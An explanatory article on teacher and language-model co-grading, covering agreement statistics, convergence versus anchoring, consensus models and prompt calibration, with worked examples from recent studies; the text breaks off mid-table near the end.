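# Convergence and anchoring when teachers and language models grade together

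## How AI-assisted grading works and how agreement between graders is measured

In AI-assisted grading, a teacher and a large language model mark student work together. A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text that produces text in reply to written instructions. Given a question and a student's answer, it can propose a mark and a comment, and the teacher decides what the student receives. The method suits essays, proofs and short written answers, where a fixed answer key helps little.

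Teachers and models often grade in rounds. In each round the model grades, the teacher responds, and either or both may change how they grade before the next round. If the difference between their grades shrinks over successive rounds, they are converging. The model may have adopted the teacher's standard, or the teacher may have moved towards the model's, and students have reason to care which happened. To find out, one has to know who saw whose grades and when, and how to measure the distance between two sets of grades.

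### One answer, three workflows

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reproduces part of a student's story about an unexpected visitor. The student wrote it in a mock exam for the GCSE, the national exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. The rubric (the written criteria for awarding marks) allows up to 24 marks for content and organisation and up to 16 for technical accuracy. Two examiners, working separately, each gave the story 19 out of 40. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher working alone would also give it 19 and a language model would give it 24.

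When the model goes first, it receives the question, the rubric and the story, and returns 24 with a comment. The teacher then reads the story with the 24 on the screen. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose this kind of workflow for university mathematics. The model drafts a score, a rationale and a confidence level. Another automated pass compares students' answers and flags inconsistent scores. The instructor then approves, revises or rejects the draft, or recalibrates the grader. If the teacher changes the 24 to 21, the 21 is an override, which is a final human grade that differs from the model's suggestion. The school's records then contain the 24 and the 21, but not the 19 the teacher would have given without seeing the model's score.

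When the teacher grades first, the 19 is recorded before the model's 24 appears, so it is an independent grade, meaning one given without seeing any other grader's mark. The teacher may then keep or revise it, and readers of the record can see how large any revision was. This order takes time because the teacher has to mark every story in full and the model serves only as a check.

In a parallel workflow, neither grader sees the other's mark. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) used this workflow in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* for 1,200 exam answers on operating-system commands. Three instructors graded every answer on a platform that hid the other instructors' names and scores, and four language models then graded the same answers. For the story, the two marks would be 19 and 24, and the school would need a rule for resolving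 the gap, such as a third reading whenever two marks differ by more than three.

### What the teacher can send back

The simplest feedback is a corrected mark, such as 19 instead of 24. It shows the size and direction of one error but not the reason for it. The teacher may have disliked the plot or the spelling, or may mark everyone lower.

An edited comment gives more information than a changed grade alone. If the model praised a story's imagery and the teacher writes instead that the images pile up without helping the plot, the correction includes a reason and points to a passage. Changing the rubric has a broader effect, because a new rule, such as "credit imagery only where it fits the tone", applies to every story, including those on which the two graders already agreed.

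That breadth has a drawback, as Sapkota and Murshed's exam data illustrate. Their first instructions made the models withhold credit for partly correct mathematics, so they wrote a more generous version. The average error per question fell for all six models they tested, including ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, whose error fell from 2.29 points to 1.87. But on the last of the seven questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended's error rose from 2.61 points to 2.93.

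None of this feedback permanently changes an ordinary language model, because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same. A correction typed into a conversation can affect later marks in that conversation, because the earlier text is sent again with each new request, but a new session starts without it. For a correction to affect marks in a later session, a person or a piece of software has to change the model's instructions, add the corrected story as an example, or train the weights further. Products with a "memory" feature do the first of these automatically by saving notes and inserting them into later instructions. Sapkota and Murshed point out that simple graders often keep no record of earlier decisions even from one script to the next.

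### Measuring how closely two graders agree

Suppose a teacher and a model independently grade the same 20 short answers on a three-level scale. The table shows how many answers received each pair of marks.

| | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 | Model gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gave 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Teacher gave 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Teacher gave 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

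Exact agreement is the share of answers that both graders marked identically. Here, those answers lie on the table's diagonal and total 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 out of 20, or 70%. Adjacent agreement also counts marks one level apart. It is 100% here, but high adjacent agreement is easy to reach on a short scale.

The mean difference is the average of the model's mark minus the teacher's. In this table it is zero because both graders average 2.0, even though they gave different marks to six of the 20 answers. The model marked three of those answers one level higher than the teacher did and three one level lower, so the differences cancel. The mean absolute error avoids this by ignoring the direction of each difference. Here it is 6/20, or 0.3 of a level.

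Two graders who never read the answers would still match now and then. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed exact agreement and C is the agreement to expect by chance. To find C, take the rates at which each grader hands out each level. The teacher gives a 1 to 30% of answers and the model to 25%, so by luck alone both would give a 1 to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of them. For level 2 the figure is 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, and for level 3 it is 7.5% again. That makes C = 0.35, and

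κ = (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.54.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Chance agreement can be defined in more than one way. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, also describes a version in which each observer picks every category with equal probability. With three levels, C would then be one third and the coefficient 0.55.

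Plain kappa counts every miss alike, so a 1 marked as a 3 does no more damage than a 1 marked as a 2. Quadratic weighted kappa, usually shortened to QWK, charges for distance. On a scale with K levels, a pair of marks i and j gets the weight

w = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

and QWK is 1 minus the weighted sum of the observed disagreements divided by the weighted sum of those expected by chance. In the table a one-level miss has weight ¼ and a two-level miss has weight 1. The six observed misses add up to 6 × ¼ = 1.5. By chance, the same totals would produce on average ten one-level misses and three two-level misses, which add up to 5.5. So QWK = 1 − 1.5/5.5 = 0.73. Now keep the totals and the 14 matches but make two of the six misses two levels wide. Kappa stays at 0.54, while QWK drops to 0.45.

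Li, Kurimchak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 studies in *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* and found that 41.8% used QWK, more than any other agreement measure. When most marks fall on one or two levels, QWK's correction for chance can make the coefficient misleadingly high or low. For example, if a teacher gives 19 of 20 answers a 2 and the model gives all 20 a 2, exact agreement is 95% but QWK is zero. To guard against this problem, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) reported adjacent agreement alongside QWK in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*.

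Correlation is a different sort of measure. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line; Spearman's does the same for the rank order. The marks need not be equal for either to be perfect. Here are five answers marked out of 10:

| Answer | Teacher | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 6 |

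The correlation is 1, but every mark is two points too low, so exact agreement is zero and the mean difference is −2. Plain kappa is −0.14, slightly worse than chance, and QWK is 0.50. A school with a pass mark of 5 would fail students B and C, whom the teacher had passed.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes in two forms that treat such an offset differently. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between students:

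ICC = student variance / (student variance + grader variance + leftover variance)

For the five answers, the student variance is 2.5, the variance due to one grader being harsher is 2, and no other variance remains, so the absolute-agreement form gives 2.5/4.5 = 0.56. The consistency form leaves out the grader variance and gives 1. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues used the absolute form to compare their instructors with each other and the consistency form for the models, reasoning that a constant offset can be corrected by simple addition, whereas a wrong ordering of students is hard to fix. That is reasonable in a research comparison, but if a school releases the harsher grader's marks unadjusted, every student loses two points.

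Agreement on the ranking of students and agreement on the level of scores can also move in opposite directions. In Sapkota and Murshed's 28-student exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended's scores under the strict instructions had a correlation of 0.58 with the human totals and an average error of 12.66 points. Under the generous instructions, the error fell to 8.00 points, but the correlation also fell, to 0.34. Reporting only one of these measures could mislead readers about whether the change improved the grading.

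### Reliability, validity and the human yardstick

Reliability is how consistent grades would be if someone independently graded the work again. Validity is how well grades reflect the quality the assessment is meant to measure. If a grader marked essays only by word count, the marks would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested a grader that scores essays by length alone. They used 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They used 100 of the human scores to set the word count required for each level, then scored the remaining essays and reached a QWK of 0.688 with the human raters. That was higher than the QWK of any of the 18 open-weight models (models whose weights are public) that they ran without such tuning.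 They present the result as a check on validity and advise against using length for grading that has consequences. Human scores in this collection rise steeply with length (a rank correlation of 0.73, against a median of 0.42 for the models), so a model could increase its agreement with the raters by also favoring long essays. Agreement with human scores is therefore evidence of validity only to the extent that the human scores are valid.

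It remains the standard test for want of anything better. No instrument reads off the true mark of a story, so researchers ask whether a model agrees with a qualified marker about as well as a second qualified marker does. If it does, replacing the second marker with the model would not add to the disagreement that students already live with. Human agreement also shows how much of a mark depends on who happened to give it, and the answer varies a great deal with the task:

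- The three instructors who graded operating-system commands reached an ICC of 0.949.
- The GCSE examiners reached a QWK of 0.84 in mathematics and only 0.65 in English.
- Experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management managed a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration, according to *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026).
- Correlations between first and second markers in compulsory units of UK psychology degrees ran from 0.47 to 0.93 in an older study that Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, use as a benchmark.

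Fixed thresholds are therefore a rough guide. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) cites the common ones, which treat a QWK above 0.70 as acceptable for operational scoring and above 0.80 as strong. A model with a QWK of 0.70 would exceed the second examiner's QWK in GCSE English but fall well short of it in mathematics.

Measuring reliability by agreement also requires the graders to work independently. If the second examiner had seen the first one's 19 before reading the story, another 19 would be little evidence that the marking was reliable. Similarly, if a teacher confirms a model's mark after seeing it, agreement may be high, but it is not an estimate of reliability.

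### How closely current models match human graders

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 published and unpublished studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The reviewers recorded QWK for 38 studies, with values ranging from 0.00 to 0.97 and many below 0.70. For another 22 studies they recorded correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. They did not compute an average because some studies reported only their best result and others reported a mean or a full range.

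Agreement could vary as much within a single study as between studies. One of the 65 studies reported QWK from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, that detailed rubrics and sample essays were associated with higher agreement, and that standard research collections gave higher figures than small classroom tasks. They present these as impressions because few of the studies varied one factor at a time. Some of the disagreement may also come from the human raters, who differ among themselves. The review reflects older technology, since its studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Only three of the studies dealt with elementary pupils.

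Newer models do better in some cases. The table shows the best results from three 2026 comparisons alongside human agreement on the same kind of work.

| Source | Work graded | Measure | Human with human | Best model with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rangel and Davalos | 1,000 school essays, open-weight models | QWK | 0.745 | 0.604 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 50 of those essays, proprietary models | QWK | 0.745 | 0.748 |
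| Fox and colleagues | GCSE English | QWK | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Fox and colleagues | GCSE mathematics | QWK | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Fox and colleagues | GCSE sciences | QWK | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Operating-system commands | ICC | 0.949 | 0.888 |

The 0.748 figure is for Claude Fable 5.1. It comes from only 50 essays, so its 95% interval, 0.588 to 0.853, is too wide to separate the model from the best open-weight models on the same essays. The GCSE figures come from 32,534 answers, each marked by two examiners, though the English result covers only eight questions. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, and the answers come from that company's own mock exams.

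A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other, even without any special insight. Suppose each examiner's mark is the quality of the answer plus a personal error, and the two examiners' marks correlate at 0.65. A marker who made no errors would then correlate with each of them at the square root of 0.65, about 0.81. A steady marker who stays near the examiners' common view can therefore reach 0.75 while still making some errors. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite pattern when models of the previous generation (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3) graded graduate students' literature reviews. Two humans almost always agreed with each other better than a human and a model did.

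The single coefficients don't show how the models go wrong. All 18 open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's test clustered their scores in the middle of the scale, and 97% of their marks were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. Essays that humans scored 6 received 4.00 from the models on average, and essays that humans scored 1 received 2.15. Kimi-K2.6 showed the same clustering, even though its mean difference from the human raters was only −0.01. It matched the human score exactly on only 45% of the essays, so a teacher correcting its marks would have to make changes throughout the pile. At the two ends of the scale, those changes would raise the strongest students' marks and lower the weakest students' marks.

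In all three comparisons, no marker revised a grade after seeing the model's, and the model received no corrections from teachers over successive rounds. The figures therefore show how much the human and model grades differed before either grader had influenced the other.

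## What convergence means and why it does not show who moved

A shrinking gap between two graders counts as convergence only if it persists over several rounds, because they can agree more closely on one batch of scripts than on the last by chance. Whether the graders have converged can also depend on which difference we measure and which scripts we use.

Average grades can converge without rankings converging, as happened when Sapkota and Murshed gave one model more generous instructions. If a model marks two points low on average, telling it to add two points to every mark closes that gap, but it will still rank flowery stories above well-plotted ones if it did so before. The reverse can also happen, when a model stops rewarding flowery prose but still marks everyone two points low.

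Only convergence on new scripts indicates that the teacher's or the model's standard has changed, because the two can agree on an old script without either standard changing. After a teacher corrects a 24 to a 19, the model can match the teacher on that story by repeating the 19, which is still in the conversation. To match the teacher on next week's stories, it needs some version of the rule behind the correction. Similarly, a teacher who moves toward the model's mark on one story may mark the next one exactly as before.

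Convergence also has to be measured between independent grades. If the teacher would have given 19, sees the model's 24 and settles on 21, the recorded gap is three marks instead of five on the first script, before either grader has learned anything. A falling override rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Teachers override the model less often when it gets better, but also when they stop checking its grades.

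### Weight on advice

Researchers who study how people use advice measure a single revision with the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the suggested grade that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final grade − first grade) / (suggested grade − first grade)

For the story above, the weight is (21 − 19) / (24 − 19) = 0.4. A teacher who keeps the first grade has a weight of 0, and one who adopts the suggestion has a weight of 1. The formula is undefined when the first grade and the suggestion are equal, and it is crude when they are one mark apart, since a teacher using whole marks can then only have a weight of 0 or 1. If the model grades first and the teacher records only a final mark, the weight can't be calculated because there is no first grade.

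A weight of 0.4 doesn't show why the teacher moved. The teacher may have reread the story and noticed a strong paragraph, or may have deferred, meaning they moved because of the model's grade rather than new evidence in the student's work. Deferring can be sensible, depending on how much evidence the model's grade provides. The same formula applies when a model revises its grade after seeing the teacher's.

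### A model with two shares

A small piece of algebra shows what happens when both sides keep moving. Let T be the grade the teacher would give to work of a certain quality and M the grade the model would give. In each round the teacher closes a share a of the gap and the model closes a share b:

next T = T + a(M − T)

next M = M + b(T − M)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that each round multiplies the gap by (1 − a − b). If a + b lies between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks steadily towards zero. To find where the two grades meet, look at the quantity bT + aM. The teacher's move changes it by ab(M − T) and the model's move changes it by ab(T − M), and these cancel, so the quantity never changes. When both grades have reached the same value, that value must be

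(b × teacher's first grade + a × model's first grade) / (a + b)

Suppose the work deserves an 8, the teacher starts at 7 and the model starts at 5. The table compares the case where the teacher does most of the moving (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) with the case where the model does (a = 0.1, b = 0.3).

| Round | Teacher moves more: teacher | Teacher moves more: model | Model moves more: teacher | Model moves more: model | Gap in both cases |
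|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6.04 | 5.32 | 6.68 | 5.96 | 0.72 |
| In the end | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The gap depends only on a + b, so a school that logs only the gap has the same record in both cases, even though students' final grades differ by a full mark between them. A school that keeps both sets of independent grades can tell the cases apart by round 2. It can calculate the teacher's weight on advice from the first step as a = (6.4 − 7) / (5 − 7) = 0.3.

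In both endings, the teacher also moves further from the fair mark of 8, from one mark too low to either 2.5 or 1.5 marks too low. The meeting point always lies between the two starting grades, so graders who both start below 8 cannot reach it by converging. If the fair mark had been 6, the same movements would have helped, because 5.5 and 6.5 are both half a mark from it. The school cannot tell from the agreement data which of these situations it is in.

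Few studies appear to track both a teacher's and a model's grades over many rounds, so these shares are illustrations, not estimates. Real shares probably vary too. *Crowd control*, an experiment on people estimating large quantities, found that participants gave others' estimates more weight the further those estimates were from their own, though some earlier experiments had found the opposite at large distances. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that each language model conformed to a group's answers most on the tasks it found hardest, so b may be larger for difficult scripts. Models can also move outside the range that averaging allows. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that a model's confidence in the correct answer could rise above every participant's starting confidence. They attribute this to a hidden internal belief that keeps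 pulling each model regardless of the others' answers. A teacher and a model who discuss the evidence in a story might therefore both reach 8. The two-share model only describes what happens when they adjust to each other's numbers and nothing else.

### What earlier work on consensus found

The two-share model is the smallest case of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each member of a committee has an estimate of some unknown quantity, and in every period each member replaces it with a weighted average of the members' estimates. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) notes that under mild conditions all of them end up with the same belief. That belief depends on how much influence each member has. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that members gain influence by being listened to, especially by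 influential members. When a teacher and a language model grade together, the teacher's influence is b/(a + b) and the language model's is a/(a + b), so the grader that moves less has more influence, whether or not it is right.

Large groups have some protection against this. The same survey describes a 2010 result by Golub and Jackson that a large enough network converges close to the truth if first opinions are right on average and no member has too many connections. A pair of graders is too small a group for individual errors to cancel out in this way.

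In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how mutual influence affects accuracy. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and paid them for good estimates. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, depending on the question, they saw the average of their group of 12, everyone's estimates, or nothing. When students saw other people's estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. In the control condition, where they saw nothing, the answers barely converged.

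Simon Farrell replied that same year with a letter whose title states the objection, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. The typical participant's estimate had become more accurate. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues agreed and explained why this had to happen. If error means squared distance from the truth, then

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity of the estimates

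When a group's estimates become less diverse but their average stays the same, individual estimates must become more accurate on average. The researchers maintained that the group had still lost something, because after social influence the truth often lay towards the edge of the range of estimates. This may mislead an outsider who sees confident experts disagree and assumes that the truth lies somewhere in between.

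Later work found that influence can improve estimates under some conditions. Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported in 2017 that it reliably improved group estimates in networks where no one was especially central. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and concluded that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are spread. Pilgrim and Becker (2024) carried out the broadest reanalysis, in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*. Estimates drew closer together in 90% of 2,236 group trials, and individuals usually became more accurate even when their group's average got worse. The most accurate participants were also more likely to improve than to get worse.

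That is a good reason not to treat all mutual influence as contamination, but it applies only partly to grading. The equation shows why when the teacher gives a 7 and the model a 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, so the average individual error is 5, made up of 4 for their joint average of 6 and 1 for diversity. If they meet at 6.5, the average individual error falls to 2.25, but only the model's grade improves. The teacher's error rises from 1 to 2.25, so the students are worse off if the teacher's grade was the one that counted. If they meet at 5.5, even the average individual error rises, to 6.25.

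More rounds of exchange may not add much accuracy. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second.

### From rising agreement to better grading

A school that sees agreement rise from term to term might reason like this:

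1. The teacher's and the model's grades differ less than they used to.
2. They differ less because the two graders have influenced each other.
3. The model did most of the moving, towards the teacher.
4. The teacher's standard was sound, so grades nearer to it are better.

If all of these claims are true, the model's grading has improved. An agreement figure supports only the first claim, and only if the school compared independent grades of similar scripts.

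The gap between graders can shrink because one influences the other, but it can also shrink for several other reasons, such as an easier batch of scripts. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of clear-cut scripts and 50% of borderline ones. If half of the first batch is borderline, they agree on 70% of it. If only a fifth of the next batch is borderline, they agree on 82%, even though neither grader has changed.

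A clearer rubric can have the same effect. *iRULER* (2026) compared a language model's scores with those of two university writing tutors, and the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), much of the disagreement was about rules. Its two authors had a second model re-grade 41 chat-based exams. Of the 40 that had an original grade, only 35% received exactly the same grade. They repeated the exercise with the model that had given the original grades and found that the difference came from the grading approach, not the choice of model. The authors also disagreed with each other when they graded ten exams by hand, partly over whether a student's overall grade should be the average of the portions or follow the weakest one. Settling that question would bring grades closer together without changing anyone's opinion of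 any answer. If a teacher adds such a rule because the model keeps getting it wrong, the model has moved towards the teacher, but if an exam board issues it to everyone, both graders have moved towards a third party.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. If a school picks the 20 scripts with the largest gaps and has both graders mark them afresh, separately, the gaps will usually be smaller the second time, because an unusually large gap is partly bad luck and the luck does not repeat. The same thing happens when a school starts a round of corrections after one especially bad batch. People whose first guess happens to be excellent also tend to do worse next time, whatever they hear in between, so Pilgrim and Becker judged each person's skill from that person's answers to other questions. Lorenz and colleagues had a control condition, but a school that only watches its agreement figures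 has neither safeguard.

Finally, both graders may drift towards the middle of the scale. The table gives marks out of 10 for the same five stories.

| Story | Teacher, early | Model, early | Teacher, late | Model, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The mean absolute error falls from 1.2 to 0.8, which counts as convergence, but the correlation between the graders falls from 0.71 to zero. Their marks are closer because they have stopped telling the students apart. The open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested already clustered their marks in the middle of the scale, so a teacher who moved towards such a model would produce part of this pattern even if the model didn't change.

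If a school can exclude these causes, it still has to find out who moved. The gap can't show this because it reflects only the sum a + b, not a or b separately. The school would have to check whether the teacher's independent grades for comparable work had shifted.

No measure of agreement with the teacher can show whether the teacher's standard is sound. A model that adopts the standard completely (a = 0 in the example) gives the work a 7 when it deserves an 8. If the teacher moves as well, the final grade can be less accurate than the one the better grader started with. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes this outcome in human crowds that share a bias, where people move towards the common values and reach an apparent agreement that can be far from the truth.

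Language models can also move further from human marks when they grade together. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired model judges, one instructed to be strict and the other lenient, to score 600 Korean essays. After scoring independently, the judges read each other's scores and reasons and could revise their own, in four rounds. The researchers compared the average of the final scores with human marks on a scale from 1 to 5. The pairs had a typical error (the root mean square error, in which large misses weigh more) of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for a single neutral judge working alone. They also ranked the essays less accurately, with a correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.50. The error generally grew after the first exchange.

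The agreed scores were well below the midpoint between the scores that strict and lenient judges gave on their own, as would happen if the lenient judges moved further. Discussion was not harmful in itself, since pairs of neutral judges had an error of 0.73, much closer to the single judge's, and strict judges did even worse alone than in discussion. The judges were mostly small models, and only GPT-4o-mini came from a leading American laboratory's commercial range, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

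### Three models marking an oral exam

The same question arises in a real course at New York University. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a final exam in which a voice agent questioned each student and three language models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, marked the transcript. Each model first scored five aspects of the student's performance from 0 to 4 on its own. It then read the other two models' scores, reasons and quotations, labelled only "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and could revise its own scores. Claude then combined everything into a final grade. The models converged after one exchange, on transcripts they had already marked, and no teacher took part.

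Agreement rose sharply in both groups of students. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two graders. Researchers usually consider 0.80 good.

| | Autumn 2025, before | Autumn 2025, after | Spring 2026, before | Spring 2026, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 36 | 37 | 37 |
| All three models gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
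| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Gemini's lead over Claude, out of 20 | 3.25 | 1.08 | 1.97 | 0.38 |

Ipeirotis and Rizakos considered whether the convergence was anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on a later judgement, regardless of the number's value as evidence. They concluded that it "reads as reasoning, not anchoring", but could not rule anchoring out. Their first reason is that the models cited particular passages of the transcript when they changed a score. In the printed example, a model lowered two scores after accepting its peers' points. It refused to lower two others, in one case because a peer had overlooked the student's proposal for escalating problems to lawyers. Their second reason is that the movement was uneven. In autumn, Gemini, the most lenient model, lowered its scores by 1.3 points on average, while Claude raised its scores by 0.9 and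 GPT-5 by 0.3.

The lopsidedness is weak evidence, because the model furthest from the rest would also move most under plain averaging. Before the discussion, the average totals were 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude, with a mean of 14.3. If every model had moved two thirds of the way towards that mean, Gemini would have dropped 1.3 points, Claude would have gained 0.9 and GPT-5 would have gained 0.4, which is almost exactly what happened. The panel's overall mean was still 14.3 after the discussion, so, as in the Zurich experiment, the graders converged around an unchanged average.

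The quotations are better evidence, since a model that merely split differences would have no reason to keep some scores and change others. But the instructions required every model to justify each decision from the transcript, so it would have produced quotations whatever had caused the change. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) show that a prior score can shift a model's marks even when it carries no information. They attached random low scores, presented as earlier evaluations, to 20 fixed texts. Seven of the eight models they tested gave lower marks with these scores than without them. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-4.1's marks dropped by 0.41 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect in the one model-task combination they tried. Changing how low the random score was made comparatively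 little difference, so the models seem to have reacted more to the presence of a low earlier score than to its exact value.

Unlike the exam panel's scores, those scores came without arguments. Song and colleagues came closer to the panel's situation when they let their judges read each other's reasons with all the numbers removed. The judges then disagreed more, which suggests that visible scores produce some agreement beyond what the reasons produce. Yet the results were even further from the human marks, so seeing the numbers had not caused the judges' inaccuracy. The most likely explanation for the exam panel's convergence is a mixture of argument and averaging, in unknown proportions.

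The gap between the two models' grades also shrank from one group of students to the next, for reasons other than discussion. Before any discussion, Gemini's grades were 3.25 points higher than Claude's in autumn and 1.97 points higher in spring. The grading instructions were identical, so nothing from the autumn discussions had carried over to the models. Between the two terms, Ipeirotis and Rizakos had switched to a newer version of Gemini, fixed faults in how the voice agent asked questions, and given more class time to a topic on which students had done badly.

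Agreement among models does not establish that their grades are valid, as the paper acknowledges. In an informal comparison, the instructor and a teaching assistant independently graded all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the lenient outlier, partly because the instructor knew that the course had covered some topics thinly. After reading the passages that the stricter models had quoted, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. This may have been a fair response to evidence overlooked the first time, or it may have been deference to the models. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because the instructor saw the scores and the quotations together.

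## How the model can learn a teacher's standard

A teacher's correction is lost when the conversation ends unless someone builds it into the grading process. A school can change the model's instructions or examples, train its weights, or adjust the marks after the model produces them. These methods preserve different parts of the teacher's standard, and some carry over to a new model better than others.

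### Rewritten instructions and worked examples

The easiest method is to rewrite the prompt, which contains the instructions and the work to grade. A teacher can do this without technical help. For example, a teacher who keeps lowering the marks of stories with too much imagery can add a rule about it, or paste in a marked story with the reason for its mark. The model may interpret the rule differently from the teacher. A marked story shows how the teacher applies the rule, but the model has to infer which features earned the mark.

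*Calibrating Generative AI for Second Language Writing Assessment* (Farzi, 2024) reports an early and clean case of one-sided movement. The course professor marked 60 essays by 30 learners of English at a Canadian university, using four five-point scales and without seeing the model's marks. ChatGPT 3.5 graded the same essays with three successive prompts. The first contained little beyond the rubric, and the model penalised small language errors heavily, even in well-argued essays. The second told it to be lenient about errors that left the meaning clear and to give organisation and argument as much weight as accuracy. The third added samples of high, medium and low performance on each scale.

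| Prompt | Kappa | Correlation | Mean difference, model minus professor | Effect size | Implied spread of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.52 | 0.76 | −2.45 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Clarified rubric | 0.71 | 0.85 | −1.70 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| Clarified rubric and samples | 0.89 | 0.94 | −0.95 | 0.13 | 7.3 |

The professor's marks were fixed, so only the model's marks could move and the teacher's share a was zero. The model closed 31% of the average gap after the first revision and 44% of the remaining gap after the second.

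The size of the improvement is less certain, because the last column of the table doesn't fit the others. An effect size of this kind is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so dividing the mean difference by the effect size recovers that standard deviation. (The t statistics that Farzi reports give nearly the same values.) It doubles between the first prompt and the third, although the differences between two sets of marks normally become more uniform as their correlation rises. For two graders whose marks are equally spread,

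spread of differences = spread of marks × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

A correlation of 0.94 and a spread of differences of 7.3 would require each grader's marks to have a standard deviation of about 21 points. Four five-point scales add up to at most 20 points, so at least one of the final figures is almost certainly wrong. The error bears on Farzi's finding that the remaining gap of 0.95 points was no longer statistically significant. If the marks had kept the spread of about 5.3 points implied by the first row, the same gap would have been clearly significant, with a t statistic of about 4 instead of 1.02.

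Farzi also revised the prompts and measured the improvement on the same 60 essays, and reports no test on new ones. The only benchmark was one professor's marks, a limitation that Farzi acknowledges. The study therefore shows that rewriting a prompt can bring a model much closer to one person's marks on a known set of essays, but not how well the model would match that professor on new ones.

*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports no such rise across three batches. GPT-4o scored middle and high school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence, using a prompt with a rubric and scored examples. Its kappa with human raters stayed between 0.731 and 0.754. The first prompt may already have contained most of what the model could use, or the exchanges between batches may have taught it nothing. When the researchers removed both the context from the prompts and the human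 oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance. Because they removed both together, the drop doesn't show whether the earlier agreement had depended on the context or the oversight.

Showing a model more human marks doesn't reliably help either. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The human markers' overall average was 66.1 out of 100.

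| What the models received | Average overall mark compared with the human average | Reduction in the spread of marks, averaged over criteria |
|---|---|---|
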